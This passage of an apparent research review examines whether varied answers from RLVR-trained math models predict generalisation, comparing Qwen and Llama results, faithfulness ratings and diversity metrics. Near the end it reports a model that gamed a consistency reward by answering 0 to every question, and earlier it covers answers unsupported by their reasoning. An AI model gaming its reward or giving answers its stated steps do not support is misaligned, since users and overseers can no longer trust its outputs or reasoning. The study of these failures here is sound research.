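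Variety also seems more informative in accurate models. Yao, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity-Aware Policy Optimization for Large Language Model Reasoning*, compared 12 models on competition mathematics. They measured variety as the share of equations in 16 responses that were distinct. They then took the problems each model had failed at temperature 0 and counted how many it solved within 16 sampled attempts.

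Among models with accuracy above 40%, variety accounted for 81% of the differences in this second measure. Among weaker models, there was no significant relationship. One likely reason is that the measure of variety included equations from incorrect responses, so a weak model could score high on variety by making many different mistakes. Even for the stronger models, success within 16 attempts doesn't show that a model has learned a method that carries over to harder problems.

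*Diverse Thinking Schemata Elicit Better Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that models with more varied answers tend to be more accurate. In one mathematics competition, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not consistently beat a small DeepSeek model on either variety or accuracy, which the paper takes as evidence that general capability doesn't explain the link. This is inconclusive because the small model specialises in reasoning and could be more capable at competition mathematics.

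### RLVR on eight problems

Rahman and colleagues' comparison of Qwen and Llama models is the clearest case of variety being misleading. They ran RLVR on 8 to 2,048 problems from mathematics, science or generated graph puzzles. For each model, they kept only problems that it solved in 1 to 15 of 16 attempts. When they used eight problems, each one appeared eight times in every batch of 64.

A model can quickly master so few problems. Rahman and colleagues define reward saturation as the first training step at which the average reward reaches 99% of its highest value in the run. If the average reward peaks at 0.95, the run saturates when that reward first reaches 0.9405. The term describes a whole training run, whereas "saturated problem" describes a single problem. The table shows three models trained on eight mathematics problems. AMC is a set of 40 competition questions.

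| Model | Step at saturation | MATH-500 gain by then | AMC gain by then | Best later change on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 302 | 29.7 points | 18.7 points | +1.5 points |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 170 | 32.1 points | 12.7 points | +0.9 points |
| Llama3.2-3B-Instruct | 55 | 10.8 points | 8.8 points | −1.9 points |

The Llama model saturated fastest and improved least. Training continued to step 496, but the model's best later score on MATH-500 was 1.9 points below its score at saturation. Training on more problems helped, and Llama models needed at least 512 to improve substantially.

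How quickly a model saturates is only a rough guide to how much it improves on MATH-500. Qwen2.5-1.5B saturated much sooner than the version with extra mathematical training, yet gained slightly more. The paper's appendix puts Qwen2.5-1.5B's gain at 42.6 points instead of 32.1, but both figures are far above the Llama model's gain.

Rahman and colleagues conclude that the Llama model mostly memorised answers, and a second experiment supports this. They replaced the correct answers to some of 2,048 training problems with wrong ones and rewarded the models for giving the wrong answers. The Llama model's training reward rose at nearly the same rate however many answers were wrong, which would be unexpected if it had to derive each answer. Its accuracy on test problems fell once half the training answers were wrong, while the Qwen models tolerated up to 70% wrong answers in mathematics and science.

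The second result has a possible explanation besides memorisation. The researchers used each model's most common wrong answer as the replacement, so training may partly have reinforced mistakes the model already made.

### How the study measured variety and faithfulness

To measure variety, Rahman and colleagues sampled 16 responses to each of eight problems and had GPT-4o judge whether pairs of responses used different strategies. A program then put similar responses into the same group. If there are K groups and a share pᵢ of the responses falls in group i, the score is

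variety = (e^H − 1) / (K − 1), where H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

The quantity e^H is the effective number of groups. With a single group, the score is 0.

On its training problems, the Llama model scored higher than the Qwen models, especially after saturation. But dividing by K − 1 makes the score depend on how evenly responses are spread across groups, not on how many groups there are. If 16 responses split evenly between two strategies, the score is 1. If they split 10–2–2–2 among four, the effective number of groups rises from 2 to 2.9, but the score falls to 0.64. The Llama model's higher score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that it used more strategies.

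The lead also depended on which problems the researchers used. On MATH-500, the Llama model's solutions were much less varied than on its training problems, and late in training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B had the most varied correct responses.

Reasoning faithfulness is how well the written steps support the final answer. Another model, OpenAI's o3, rated each response's faithfulness as aligned, partially aligned or misaligned, regardless of whether the answer was correct. Suppose the right answer is 13 but the steps consistently lead to 12. The response is aligned if its final answer is 12 and misaligned if its final answer is 13, even though 13 earns the reward.

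In mathematics, far fewer of the Llama model's correct responses were aligned than the Qwen models'. The Llama model's lead in variety disappeared when the researchers counted only aligned responses. In science, nearly all responses from every model were aligned, but the mathematical Qwen model's aligned responses varied the most. Rahman and colleagues report that in each of the three subjects, the best-performing model had the most variety among its aligned responses.

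That pattern is suggestive, but the evidence for it is limited. Each measurement used only eight problems. The researchers compared o3's labels with those of two other models, which agreed with it fairly well (Cohen's kappa of 0.75 and 0.65, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). However, this check covered 16 outputs from a Qwen model and none from Llama, where the labels matter most. A small check by people found only fair agreement.

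### Teaching the Llama model to reason first

If unsupported steps were the problem, teaching a Llama model to write better reasoning before RLVR should help. Rahman and colleagues tested this with Llama3.2-3B-Base, the version without Meta's instruction training. They first trained one copy on about 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and left another unchanged. They then ran SFT on both copies with the same 43,500 problems, using either long written reasoning followed by the solution or the solution alone.

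SFT on long reasoning delayed saturation and made more responses aligned. It also restored the missing generalisation. After RLVR on eight problems, the models that had this SFT improved modestly on mathematics and science tests without the extra mathematical text, and much more with it. SFT on solutions alone didn't produce such gains from eight problems, even after the extra text.

This is better evidence than a comparison between model families, because all four versions started from the same model. But it doesn't isolate the effect of faithfulness. The solutions without long reasoning still contained worked steps, as the paper's example shows. The longer texts added searching and checking, and had nearly four times as many tokens. Any of these differences could have helped. The experiment also didn't vary the number of routes per problem.

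### Comparing families and changing one model

The Qwen and Llama models differed in much more than the variety of their answers. The Qwen models had twice as much pre-training data, and the mathematical version had another trillion tokens of mathematics. So Rahman and colleagues treat the two families as examples of stronger and weaker preparation, not as a test of variety alone.

Some of the Qwen models' gains may also come from memory. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the rest word for word for 54.6% of the problems, and Llama3.1-8B for 3.8%. Neither model completed any of the problems published after the Qwen models. They also found that much of the Qwen model's apparent gain from RLVR came from adapting to the prompt format, which the instruction-trained Llama model could already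 follow. Both effects could widen the gap between model families that Rahman and colleagues found, though they used smaller models.

The contrast is less clear on the generated graph puzzles, which avoid leaked test answers. After training on eight puzzles, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 19.8 points on one type by saturation, while Llama3.1-8B gained 1.8. On the other type, the Llama model gained slightly more, 10.1 points against 8.3.

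Even if model families with more varied answers generalise worse, making one model's answers more varied could still help it. Suppose family A gains 30 points when its variety is 0.3 and 34 when it is 0.5, while family B gains 10 points at 0.6 and 14 at 0.8. Family B is more varied and gains less, but raising variety by 0.2 adds four points in both. The two studies don't contradict each other, because Rahman and colleagues compared families, while Zhang and colleagues varied the solutions given to one starting model.

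Yao and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the grade-school problems of GSM8K, with and without a bonus for spreading probability more evenly over possible next tokens. Single-attempt accuracy was higher with the bonus on all four tests, three of which are harder than the training problems.

| Test | Ordinary RLVR | RLVR with the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 88.7% | 91.7% |
| MATH-500 | 75.6% | 78.2% |
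| College Math | 46.2% | 47.6% |
| OlympiadBench | 38.2% | 40.1% |

This is modest evidence that variety on easy problems can help with harder ones. The bonus could have increased variety of wording as much as variety of method, and gains of two or three points could partly reflect differences between training runs. Yao and colleagues gave the bonus only for correct responses, which fits the finding about unsupported steps. When they gave it for every response, it also increased the variety of wrong ones.

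Varied routes may help when their steps support the answer, which would reconcile these results. A model learns nothing useful for harder problems from a route that ends in a lucky guess. But a supported answer can still be wrong. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026), adding solutions with wrong final answers to the SFT data improved generalisation. The larger dataset may explain the gain, but many of the added solutions probably contained useful steps before the mistake.

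### Four kinds of system

Variety and generalisation can occur in any combination. The last cell of the table uses another model from Rahman and colleagues, a Qwen2.5-3B trained on science questions. Training rewarded it for giving answers that agreed with each other, rather than correct ones, and it learned to answer 0 to every question. In one response, it correctly calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sugar, then gave 0 as its final answer.

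| | Generalises | Generalises poorly or not at all |
|---|---|---|
| **Varied** | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B after RLVR on eight problems, with varied correct solutions to new problems | The table with ten solutions to each puzzle; Llama3.2-3B-Instruct after RLVR on eight problems |
| **Not varied** | The calculator; GPT-5.6 Sol, which solved graph problems at several levels but rarely in more than one way | The Qwen model that answers 0 to everything |

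Testing on new problems separates the two columns, particularly if a program generates the problems at several levels of difficulty. The stored table fails on any new puzzle, even an easy one. A system that solves new easy puzzles but not harder ones has learned a method that is either unreliable over more steps or doesn't cover what the harder puzzles need.

Checking whether the steps support the answer exposes the model that answers 0 and many of the Llama model's solutions, but not the stored table, whose solutions could all be sound. Altering the problems, as in the perturbation tests described earlier, would expose the table. Another test is to change a number partway through a written solution and let the model continue. If the final answer doesn't change when it should, the model probably isn't using those steps.

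The difference between the rows is easy to mismeasure. A measure of variety should count only correct solutions, and it should compare models on the same problems with the same number of correct solutions from each. It should also count different methods, not different phrasings. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026) found that changes in wording, layout or notation can inflate common diversity measures even when every solution takes the same approach.
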